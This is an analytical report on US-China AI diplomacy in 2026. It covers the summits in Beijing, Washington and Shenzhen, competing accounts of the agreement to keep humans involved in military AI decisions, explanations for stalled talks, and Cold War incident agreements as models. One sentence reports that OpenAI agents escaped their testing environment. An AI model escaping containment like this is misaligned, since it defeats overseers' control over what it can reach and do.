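Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had held a constructive exchange about AI and agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but does not mention AI.

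Washington acknowledged the agreement despite the omission. The newsletter article reports that Bessent called talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. But he described their purpose narrowly, as stopping powerful AI models from reaching non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had seemed to want something broader when he spoke of a "race to the top" on safety. None of these statements proposed limits on the two countries' own weapons.

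The two leaders also agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear strategy, strategic stability usually means that neither side would gain by striking first. The leaders applied the phrase to the whole relationship, including trade. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, argues that the two governments meant different things by it. Liu calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington could advertise deals and Beijing could advertise a doctrine.

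Chinese specialists, who did not speak for their government, filled in some of what the official announcement had left out. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that other nuclear powers, including Russia, Britain and France, could join the Lima statement, and that the United States and China could turn it into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. He thought the two countries would need red lines that both could accept.

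Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted the two sides to exchange incident reports and model-testing methods as equals, and warned that China would not passively accept rules the United States had drawn up alone. She also wanted the talks to stick to high-risk subjects, such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and red lines in nuclear command, and said security should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI. Her last condition would be hard to meet, because the same chips and models have both civilian and military uses.

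Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest. China did not confirm this timetable, and the talks did not start until September. In the meantime, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for a dialogue because it feared losing the AI race, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected further American controls on Chinese AI. An offer to talk can therefore look like weakness to the other side, and may not reduce its suspicion.

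### Washington, September 2026

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the first exchange took place alongside trade talks, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it the two countries' first AI dialogue, but their officials had already met in Geneva in 2024. The 2026 exchange was the first under Trump. Holding it alongside trade talks was also a change from Geneva, where diplomats and security officials led the discussions. Bessent worked on the incident channel for the United States.

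The two presidents described their aims differently. On 24 September, the day they met at the White House, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was also China's position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But at the summit Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump's remark did not match what Xi said in public, though he may have meant only that China did not want binding limits either.

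The summit nevertheless produced two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists the same two items in slightly different words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes. The next exchange would come "by November 2026" in the American text but "in November 2026" in the Chinese text, so an October meeting would have fit only the American wording.

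The White House also claimed that both sides would use its term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the term does not appear in the Chinese list.

The channel's purpose was also unclear. Berkowitz points out that neither government had explained which incidents were serious enough to report or what a report would contain. If an uncrewed patrol boat rammed a frigate, for instance, officials might treat the collision as an AI incident, a naval incident or both.

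The Chinese list ends with a separate item for naval incidents, under which the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The item contains no reference to AI, but the memorandum may matter more to military AI than the dialogue does, because it would involve the people who command the ships and aircraft. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in any of this, but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

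China welcomed the result. *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Beijing presents the dialogue as a useful route for AI's development as well as a precaution. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account with ties to China's state broadcaster, gave a more detailed Chinese view of the next session in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person involved on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

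玉渊谭天 suggested three tasks. The two sides could define and grade AI risks, since they could hardly coordinate if they disagreed about what a major risk was. They could decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. They could also give China a full part in discussions about AI and let more countries be heard. Its examples were models that escape control, threats to public safety and deepfakes, and none concerned weapons. So even if the November session had followed this list in full, it would not have covered most military uses of AI.

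### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent said that the next leaders' summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the AI dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

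Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the APEC summit. The public accounts of what they agreed about AI vary widely.

| Account | On AI in general | On military decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese readout, on Xi's remarks | The two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control | Nothing |
| Chinese readout, on Trump's remarks | The two countries should cooperate more on "super intelligence" | Nothing |
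| Trump, in public | Guardrails are good; there should be "minimum guardrails" | No details |
| Bessent, on television the next day | No wider agreement reported | Humans must take part, with other safeguards that he did not specify |

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), China's English-language account of the meeting, presents human control over AI as a remark by Xi, not an agreement between the two leaders. The fuller Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), reports Trump's interest in cooperation on "super intelligence". It uses "artificial intelligence" in Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" only in Trump's, although the White House had said two months earlier that both sides would use the American term.

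Trump offered little more. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports him saying that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from a brief summary in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which does not explain what they would be. They could be rules for weapons, tests for commercial models or just the incident channel from September. Still, Trump's support for guardrails was a change from eight weeks earlier, when he rejected new ones.

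Bessent described the military part in a television interview on 20 November, reported by AsiaOne. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

China's silence does not prove Bessent wrong. In May the American fact sheet left out an AI agreement, but the two countries went on to hold the dialogue that China had announced. However, Bessent had publicly confirmed the planned talks in May, whereas the Chinese readout from Shenzhen does not similarly support his account in November.

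The omission should lower confidence in Bessent's account somewhat. Suppose a reader starts out 80 percent confident that the leaders made the agreement he described, and assumes China would leave a real agreement out of its readout half the time. China would certainly leave out an agreement that was never made, so the reader's confidence should fall to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67 percent.

Bessent may instead have applied Xi's general remark about human control to military decisions. Xi would have had little reason to object, because China had called for weapons under human control since 2021, and its defence ministry had repeated the principle in March 2026. Washington's position had been less certain. In January, Hegseth had ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", and in February the United States had not endorsed the principles at A Coruña. Bessent's statement is therefore better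 evidence of American policy than of Chinese policy, although he runs the Treasury and commands no forces.

### What "humans involved" would cover

Bessent described the agreement in three ways in the same interview, and the three versions would apply quite differently to some events. The broadest covered "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

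| Event | A human takes part in any decision | AI takes no major action alone | A human takes part in launching a major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun automatically shoots down a missile | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A patrol boat's software decides to ram a frigate | Forbidden | Forbidden if ramming is a major action | Allowed if an officer sent the boat out |
| An officer approves hundreds of AI-selected targets in an hour | Allowed if quick approval is enough | Allowed if quick approval is enough | Allowed |

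American and Chinese warships already carry guns with an automatic mode for stopping missiles, because a crew might have only seconds to react. The broadest version of the rule would require both navies to give up that mode. The leaders more likely had a narrower version in mind, if they had a precise rule in mind at all.

The narrower versions would require less. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, already required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it did not require a person to approve every shot. If "major" refers only to large strikes, neither country may have to change its current practice.

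None of the three versions defines human involvement, either. Sun had warned that people in nominal control often do little more than give formal approval. With 360 targets, the officer in the last row of the table would have about ten seconds for each. This could count as human involvement, but the officer would have little chance to notice that an old map had a school in the wrong place.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Without a written text, each country can follow its own version and accuse the other of breaking a promise. If an American drone fired without specific approval during a larger operation that an admiral had ordered, Washington could say that it kept the agreement because a human launched the operation. Beijing could answer, in Bessent's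 words, that humans were meant to take part in any military decision.

A vague understanding is still somewhat useful because it gives officers in both countries an argument against handing decisions over to machines, and gives diplomats a reason to ask what "major" means. It covers much more of ordinary warfare than the Lima statement does, but has a weaker basis, because both governments published the wording agreed in Lima.

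### The declaration with Russia

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their statement, given in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, which concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. The three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

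Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated it together on 3 January 2022. Seven weeks later, Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it soon made nuclear threats to discourage other countries from intervening.

The declaration sets no weapons limits and no date for the new dialogue. The Korea Times notes that the declaration also omits the three-way nuclear reductions that Trump has wanted since his first term. China has consistently refused to negotiate them, on the grounds that Washington and Moscow each have far more warheads than it does. Putin said after the summit that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the sentence about nuclear war positive but said that governments needed to act on disarmament.

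The declaration does not mention AI either. It was an obvious chance to ask Russia to join the commitment to human control over nuclear use, as Sun had proposed in May. The United States and China had accepted that wording two years earlier, and adding it would not have required any country to reduce its arsenal. The text does not show whether anyone suggested it. The three governments could still discuss the subject in the promised dialogue on nuclear risks, if they hold it.

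### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether American and Chinese officials held the AI session they had planned for November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the session as due that month. It proposed that the two sides discuss what developers must do before releasing an AI system, which is another civilian question.

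The two governments may count the Shenzhen summit as the November exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. But the Chinese readout describes a conversation between presidents and does not report a separate meeting on AI. According to the readout, Xi also said that the two countries' teams needed to keep communicating and that the leaders' agreements now required action. A few minutes at a summit would hardly have been enough to define a major risk or draw up rules for reporting incidents.

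The other promises from September showed little public sign of progress. On 10 November, Bessent still described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen does not mention the channel or the memorandum on military crisis communication. It does report a new agreement to write an action plan for "strategic stability", which could in principle cover both.

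Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, they will probably have to settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of their countries' tariff truce there.

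## Did mistrust cause the talks to fail?

Whether the talks failed depends on what people expected of them. Manoj Harjani (2024), a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, wrote a week after the Geneva meeting that it had brought together mid-level officials and had not aimed at a substantive outcome. By that standard, Geneva did not fail. But more than two years passed before another round, and the two governments have still not published a common rule for any weapons except nuclear ones. Mistrust is the usual explanation, but several others fit many of the same events, and some would hold even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other completely.

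### What each side thinks the other wants

Xiao writes that many people in China see the American approach to AI as an exclusive system of rules and alliances, and believe that the United States talks about security to hide a wish to contain China. The two countries agree about many of the dangers, including loss of control over military AI, but in her view they rarely act on this agreement because each first asks whether a proposal would help the other. She also writes that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while Chinese officials more often want trust in place before they cooperate.

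Jake Sullivan, who negotiated with China for the Biden administration, says Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Four people who attended the Geneva meeting recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls.

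Many Americans doubt China's sincerity in return. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, does not believe China's claims that it has little interest in building AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Some in Washington expect China to win concessions by pleading that it is behind, as they think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. American officials also allege that China sends spies to Track II meetings, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).

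The competing explanations make different predictions about when talks should succeed.

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Mistrust | Agreement becomes likelier as trust grows, and talks stall when either side suspects a trap |
| China's military prefers secrecy | Leaders and diplomats can agree, but talks that need Chinese officers do not happen |
| Both governments want an advantage | Each accepts limits that cost it little and refuses the rest, whoever proposes them |
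| Nobody can check promises about software | Statements and hotlines succeed, but limits on weapons fail |
| Other disputes hold the talks hostage | Talks stop when Taiwan or chips cause a quarrel, and resume when it calms down |
| The wrong ministries meet | Leaders agree on principles that no agency turns into procedures |

### Agreements without trust

Biden and Xi announced no statement on nuclear weapons and AI when they met in November 2023. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* noted that the United States would have given up nothing by signing one, because it had already committed itself to human control. The article attributed the lack of progress partly to how little the two countries had discussed military AI. They published the statement a year later in Lima. Trust had hardly grown in between, since China had suspended arms-control talks in July 2024, but officials had carried out what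 CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls "a year of grinding diplomacy."

The September 2026 agreements also came at a bad moment. On 8 September, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, two US security agencies said Chinese AI labs were copying American models by harvesting data from them on a large scale, and that the Chinese government probably knew. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington punished the labs. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI specialist at Fudan University, doubted the coming summit would produce more than a statement of principles, and thought concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis". Days later, the presidents agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel.

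EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the new American rule on access to chips took effect on November 19. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day and, according to Bessent, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

Someone who blames mistrust can reply that all these agreements required little of either government, and that mistrust matters only when a promise would mean giving something up. This is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. Mistrust may limit how far the two governments go, but it does not stop them from talking or making statements.

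Xiao's position has moved in this direction. In November 2025, replying to Sisson, she called rebuilding basic mutual trust "the only viable path forward". By March 2026, she considered strategic trust unrealistic and recommended narrow cooperation without it. David Edelman, who has taken part in the Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua for seven years, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

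### A military that would rather not talk

Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022) that the Pentagon twice asked China's military to discuss the risks of AI during his time there. Both times, he wrote, the Chinese refused to put the subject on the agenda.

Allen thought China had little reason to accept talks on military AI. The Pentagon already published its ethical principles and guidelines, so China could read them without offering anything in return. China also won praise abroad for proposing such talks, even though its armed forces were turning them down. Its diplomats could not easily have held the talks alone. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, not to the government that controls the foreign ministry, and Allen doubted that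 the ministry could speak for the army with authority.

The argument fits the Geneva talks, where no Chinese defence official was on the delegation list. The South China Morning Post reported that the two countries' defence chiefs met in Singapore a few weeks later without discussing military AI, though some observers thought they had more pressing subjects, such as Taiwan. But the Pentagon was missing from Geneva too. The White House (2024) named only its own officials and those of the State and Commerce departments.

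Allen's explanation works less well for the later part of the gap, because Washington seems to have been at least as reluctant as Beijing for much of that time. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, according to Stokes and Remler, but no discussions followed. Sullivan says he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and that they "didn't seem particularly interested". He served their political opponents, so his account may be unfair to them. But as late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of CSIS also saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks on AI governance.

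Xi leads both the party and the state, so he can make commitments on behalf of the armed forces, as he did in Lima. In September 2026, the US and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, so Chinese officers are evidently willing to discuss some dangers.

Secrecy is also hard to separate from mistrust. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* notes that China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in fields where it thinks it is behind. More trust would help if a weaker military hides its software because it expects a rival to exploit the flaws, but not if it simply wants to keep its options open. Allen noted that China's position papers of 2016 and 2018 supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons but not on developing them, while Chinese companies were exporting weapons they advertised as capable of lethal autonomy.

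### The wish to stay ahead

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. Trump rejected the idea, saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also cited American leadership as his reason for not wanting new guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

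A government that reasons like this may refuse a limit even if it is certain its rival would comply. In the earlier example of two governments deciding whether to build weapons, a government that wants only security holds back if it trusts its rival enough. A government that wants to be ahead gains more from building alone than from mutual restraint, so it builds even if it trusts its rival completely.

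This explanation accounts for American refusals that have little to do with China. In February 2026, the United States declined to endorse the REAIM principles in A Coruña. China was not leading that process and did not endorse the principles either, so Washington can hardly have suspected a Chinese trap. The principles were also not binding, which weakens another possible worry, that the United States would hold back while China did not. A few months earlier, the United States had voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command that was close to what it had already accepted in Lima.

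China may also have become more willing to talk because it felt stronger, without trusting the United States any more than before. An adviser to China's government, quoted in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, said that Beijing may no longer feel the need to link AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese labs have released a series of impressive models since April.

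Governments that want to win can still fear the same accident. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, the two sides explored reviving talks in spring 2026 because Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, had alarmed both governments. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders see the matter as more urgent now than in 2024. In September, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped their testing environment.

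The weakness of this explanation is that almost any agreement can look like a minor concession after governments have signed it. A government giving up a military use of AI in which it was ahead would be a clear counterexample, but neither the United States nor China has publicly done so.

### Promises nobody can check

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. That confidence is hard to get with software. According to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, even a formal agreement to run common safety tests on civilian models would probably require inspections or sending data-centre records to an international umpire. Armed forces would resist such checks much more strongly.

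The difficulty of checking compliance may explain why the United States and China have so far agreed on statements, a dialogue and a channel, none of which includes inspections, but not on a limit for any particular weapon. It cannot explain why the Geneva talks produced so little, because the two sides did not get as far as a promise that anyone could check. It also cannot explain why governments decline to endorse voluntary principles.

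This explanation depends on mistrust. Suppose a government that wants only security thinks its rival is 40 percent likely to keep a promise not to build. With the payoffs from the weapons example (3 for mutual restraint, 2 for building alone, −2 for restraint alone and 0 if both build), restraint is worth 0 on average and building is worth 0.8, so the government refuses to hold back. If inspections would reveal cheating early enough to cut its loss from 2 to 0.5, restraint is worth 0.9, and the government accepts even though it trusts its rival no more than before. Without inspections, it would need much more trust to accept, so its refusal results from both mistrust and the difficulty of checking.

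### Taiwan and chips

China suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, which is the best evidence that other disputes can stop the talks. China has also often asked the United States to ease its chip export controls as a condition for discussing AI. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington rejected such a trade of "chips for safety" in 2024 and should reject it again.

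Disputes over Taiwan and chips can delay a meeting, but they don't seem to decide what the two governments are willing to sign. Xi accepted the Lima statement four months after the suspension, though Taiwan was no closer to a settlement, and talks went ahead in 2026 while the chip dispute was getting worse. A government can set conditions for talks without distrusting the other side, since it may just think the other side wants them more, but this explanation doesn't fit the timing well.

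### The wrong people in the room

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies an "expertise-authority gap" as the main problem. In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models lack the authority to commit their government, and the officials with that authority know little about testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with companies but does not control their release. In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. China's nearest equivalent is a network of institutes, not an agency. The paper accepts that mistrust is still fundamental, and uses the gap to explain why talks achieve little even when leaders want them.

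Accounts of the Geneva talks differ on who lacked expertise. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. Asia Society thinks both delegations lacked technical skill. The official list complicates Singer's version because the Chinese delegation also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator, though the list doesn't show who spoke.

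The participants agree more about the preparation. Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at Brookings, called the meeting "shambolic" because each side arrived with a different idea of the agenda. Seth Center, who co-led the US delegation, says China's "scripted" diplomacy does not suit a subject as new and fluid as AI.

The evidence fits the prediction about procedures well. Neither government has publicly explained how the Lima commitment works, and there was little public sign of progress on the incident channel by November 2026. But the choice of ministries needs a separate explanation, because the two governments could have sent people who command weapons if both had wanted limits on weapons. Poor organisation explains the slow follow-up better than it explains the narrow agenda.

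### Could the mistrust be justified?

A government that rejects a deal because it expects its rival to cheat avoids a mistake if the rival would have cheated. In that case mistrust still stopped the deal, but the real obstacle was the rival's aims.

Both countries have some grounds for suspicion. Stokes and Remler cite China's poor record of complying with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement, though they still favour talks. Chinese observers can point to Sullivan's 2022 statement that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in certain technologies.

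Some of the suspicion goes beyond the evidence. Amodei's essay proposed slowing China's progress along with a general slowdown, and China's state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The newspaper had some basis for this, but Amodei runs a company, and the president had rejected his proposed slowdown. Anyone who took the essay for a US government plan would be making the mistake Jervis described, of seeing a rival as more unified than it is.

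An official described to DefenseScoop (2024) a Track II exercise that gave a clearer example of how mistrust can lead people to reject a true explanation. In the scenario, an algorithm went wrong and a weapon from one fictional country hit another's plane, killing the pilot. The participants quickly recognised that in a relationship as tense as the American-Chinese one, nobody would believe that an algorithm was to blame.

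Refusals to talk are weak evidence about motives. Suppose American officials think China's military is equally likely to be avoiding talks out of fear or to hide its plans. Suppose they also expect a frightened military to accept 60 percent of invitations and a secretive one to accept 20 percent. After the two refusals that Allen reported, they should lower the chance that fear is the reason from 50 to 20 percent. But if a frightened military would see each invitation as a trap, as Sullivan suggests, it might also accept only 20 percent, and the chance would then stay at 50 percent after the refusals.

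Removing a stated objection would provide better evidence. If Washington substantially eased its chip controls and China still refused to discuss weapons, the controls would probably have been an excuse. If China opened its military testing methods to American officers and the Pentagon still refused any limit, its complaints about Chinese secrecy would look less sincere. Either country would also provide useful evidence if it used the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure the other had not noticed.

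Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary". An American official cannot simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a risk seriously, but a detailed discussion often shows whether the other side has worked on the problem. Sheehan adds that such work does not guarantee action. A government can understand a danger and still decide to accept it.

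### How much mistrust explains

Mistrust probably explains less of the failure than many analysts assume. It helps explain why the Chinese delegation in Geneva interpreted American warnings about safety as a plan to contain China, and why neither government would accept limits it couldn't check on targeting software or drones. It explains much less of the gap in talks in 2025 and early 2026, when the Trump administration showed little interest in them, and almost nothing of the American refusals at the UN and in A Coruña.

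The wish to keep a free hand fits more of the record than any other single explanation. Greater trust might not have changed much, since even countries that trust each other have not signed a general, binding treaty on military AI. (The comparison is imperfect, because allies who never expect to fight each other have less need of one.)

This judgement relies heavily on American accounts. Allen, Sullivan, Remler, Center and Hass have all described the talks or China's refusal to hold them, but no Chinese official of similar rank has spoken as frankly. If Chinese records showed that the army turned down the Pentagon's two invitations because it feared exposing its weaknesses, mistrust would explain much more of the failure.

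## What can rivals agree on without trusting each other?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent accidents while each was preparing for nuclear war with the other. Such confidence-building measures don't require rivals to trust each other. For example, a ship's captain who signals a turn helps prevent a collision, whatever the other ship's government is planning.

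### Two Cold War agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents on 30 September 1971. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, as published by the U.S. Department of State, required each to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems and any signs of interference with those systems or their communications, and to give notice before launching missiles beyond its territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages would go over the hotline they had set up in 1963.

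A government had to report interference with its warning system, whether a spy, a fault or a computer program had caused it. But this duty applied only if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war, and the government that knew about the interference decided whether it could. The agreement included no inspections.

It is hard to show that this agreement prevented anything. After an American false alarm in November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger of such errors. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's 1983 false alarm secret for the rest of the Cold War. Either government could argue that an alarm created no risk if its officers had quickly dismissed it. The hotline has a clearer record. The two countries first used it in 1967, during the Six-Day War, and Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against hacking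 the US election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with more ordinary dangers. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships had bumped each other, and aircraft had made threatening passes. According to FAS, an American scientists' organisation, the agreement required ships watching the other navy to keep a safe distance and use accepted international signals. It banned simulating attacks on the other side's ships, performing aerobatics over them and shining lights at their bridges. The navies agreed to exchange information about incidents through their attachés and to meet every year to review the rules. In 1973, the two governments also banned simulated attacks on each other's non-military ships.

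The reviews continued even when relations were very bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules around the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that American admirals considered postponing the annual meeting, but a Pentagon legal adviser objected that it was the place to seek redress for violations. The delegation went to Moscow in May. The Americans declined the more lavish social events, and the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

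In 1983, the year of Able Archer, US navy secretary John Lehman said the Soviets had stopped some kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a review. The Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Two years later, Lehman said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He ran one of the two navies, so he was not a neutral source, and other changes in Soviet-American relations may explain part of the decline. The specific changes in practice are better evidence that the reviews helped, because each followed a complaint at a meeting.

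The rules did not settle disputes about where ships could sail. In 1988, American and Soviet ships bumped in the Black Sea when the US Navy tried to exercise a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters. The two governments then negotiated a common reading of the law, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

The US and Soviet navies both had reason to follow the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Each shadowed the other and could retaliate in kind against harassment. Any captain could see whether the other ship had come too close. Neither navy had to learn the other's intentions or reveal how its equipment worked.

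### Calls that China did not take

In January 1998, the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to consult regularly on maritime safety, and a presidential telephone link followed in April. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, where China held them. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador. Diplomats resolved the standoff in 11 days, according to the Atlantic Council's *The balloon drama was a drill*.

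In 2008 the United States and China agreed to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries. One capital requests a call or video conference and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), so a general can't simply pick up the phone in an emergency. David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings, but that when anything sensitive came up they promised to check with their leaders and then nothing happened.

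In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who refused. China's defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

General Li had taken Milley's call in October 2020, when Beijing reportedly feared an imminent American attack. Freeman and McFarland think it matters that China had an urgent reason to hear about American intentions in 2020, but not after the balloon had been shot down. They also give some credit to Track II contacts, which had told the Pentagon about Chinese fears before Milley called.

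A 2016 incident is closer to the problem of military AI. A Chinese ship seized an American uncrewed underwater vehicle, acknowledged radio requests to return it and then ignored them. Neither side seems to have used the defence link.

The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, which draws on more than 15 years of simulations with Chinese participants, finds that Chinese leaders usually don't respond in a crisis until they have agreed on who is to blame, whether an accident is plausible and what outcome they want. A junior officer who answered sooner could face charges of foreign influence, Freeman and McFarland add. American officials tend to treat the silence as hostile, when Chinese leaders may still be deliberating.

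### Why safety rules can look like a licence

Many Chinese officials have a more basic objection. They think the main danger comes from American ships and aircraft operating so close to China, and that safety rules make it easier for these operations to continue. Freeman and McFarland sum up this view as "seatbelts for speeders". In 2021, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Tan Kefei said that Washington should not claim to want a hotline while expanding its military presence in the region (Carnegie Endowment, 2021).

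The reasoning is sound. If safety rules halve the risk of each patrol but the number of patrols doubles, the total risk stays the same. But Freeman and McFarland offer no evidence that hotlines have made American commanders bolder. The United States was flying reconnaissance missions near China long before the two countries had a defence link.

The objection also makes the 1972 agreement an imperfect model. The American and Soviet navies watched each other, so both gained from rules about distance. China does much less surveillance off American coasts than the United States does off China's, so Beijing may see a rule that applies equally to both as a concession to Washington.

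China accepts some military hotlines. It agreed to one between its southern military command and Vietnam's navy, but has repeatedly avoided using its existing line with the Philippines, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. The Pacific Forum's *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer* warns that another line would give false hope of resolving crises faster. But even a slow channel can help after a crisis, and the meetings needed to maintain it can change routine behaviour, as the naval reviews did.

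### What an AI incident channel would need

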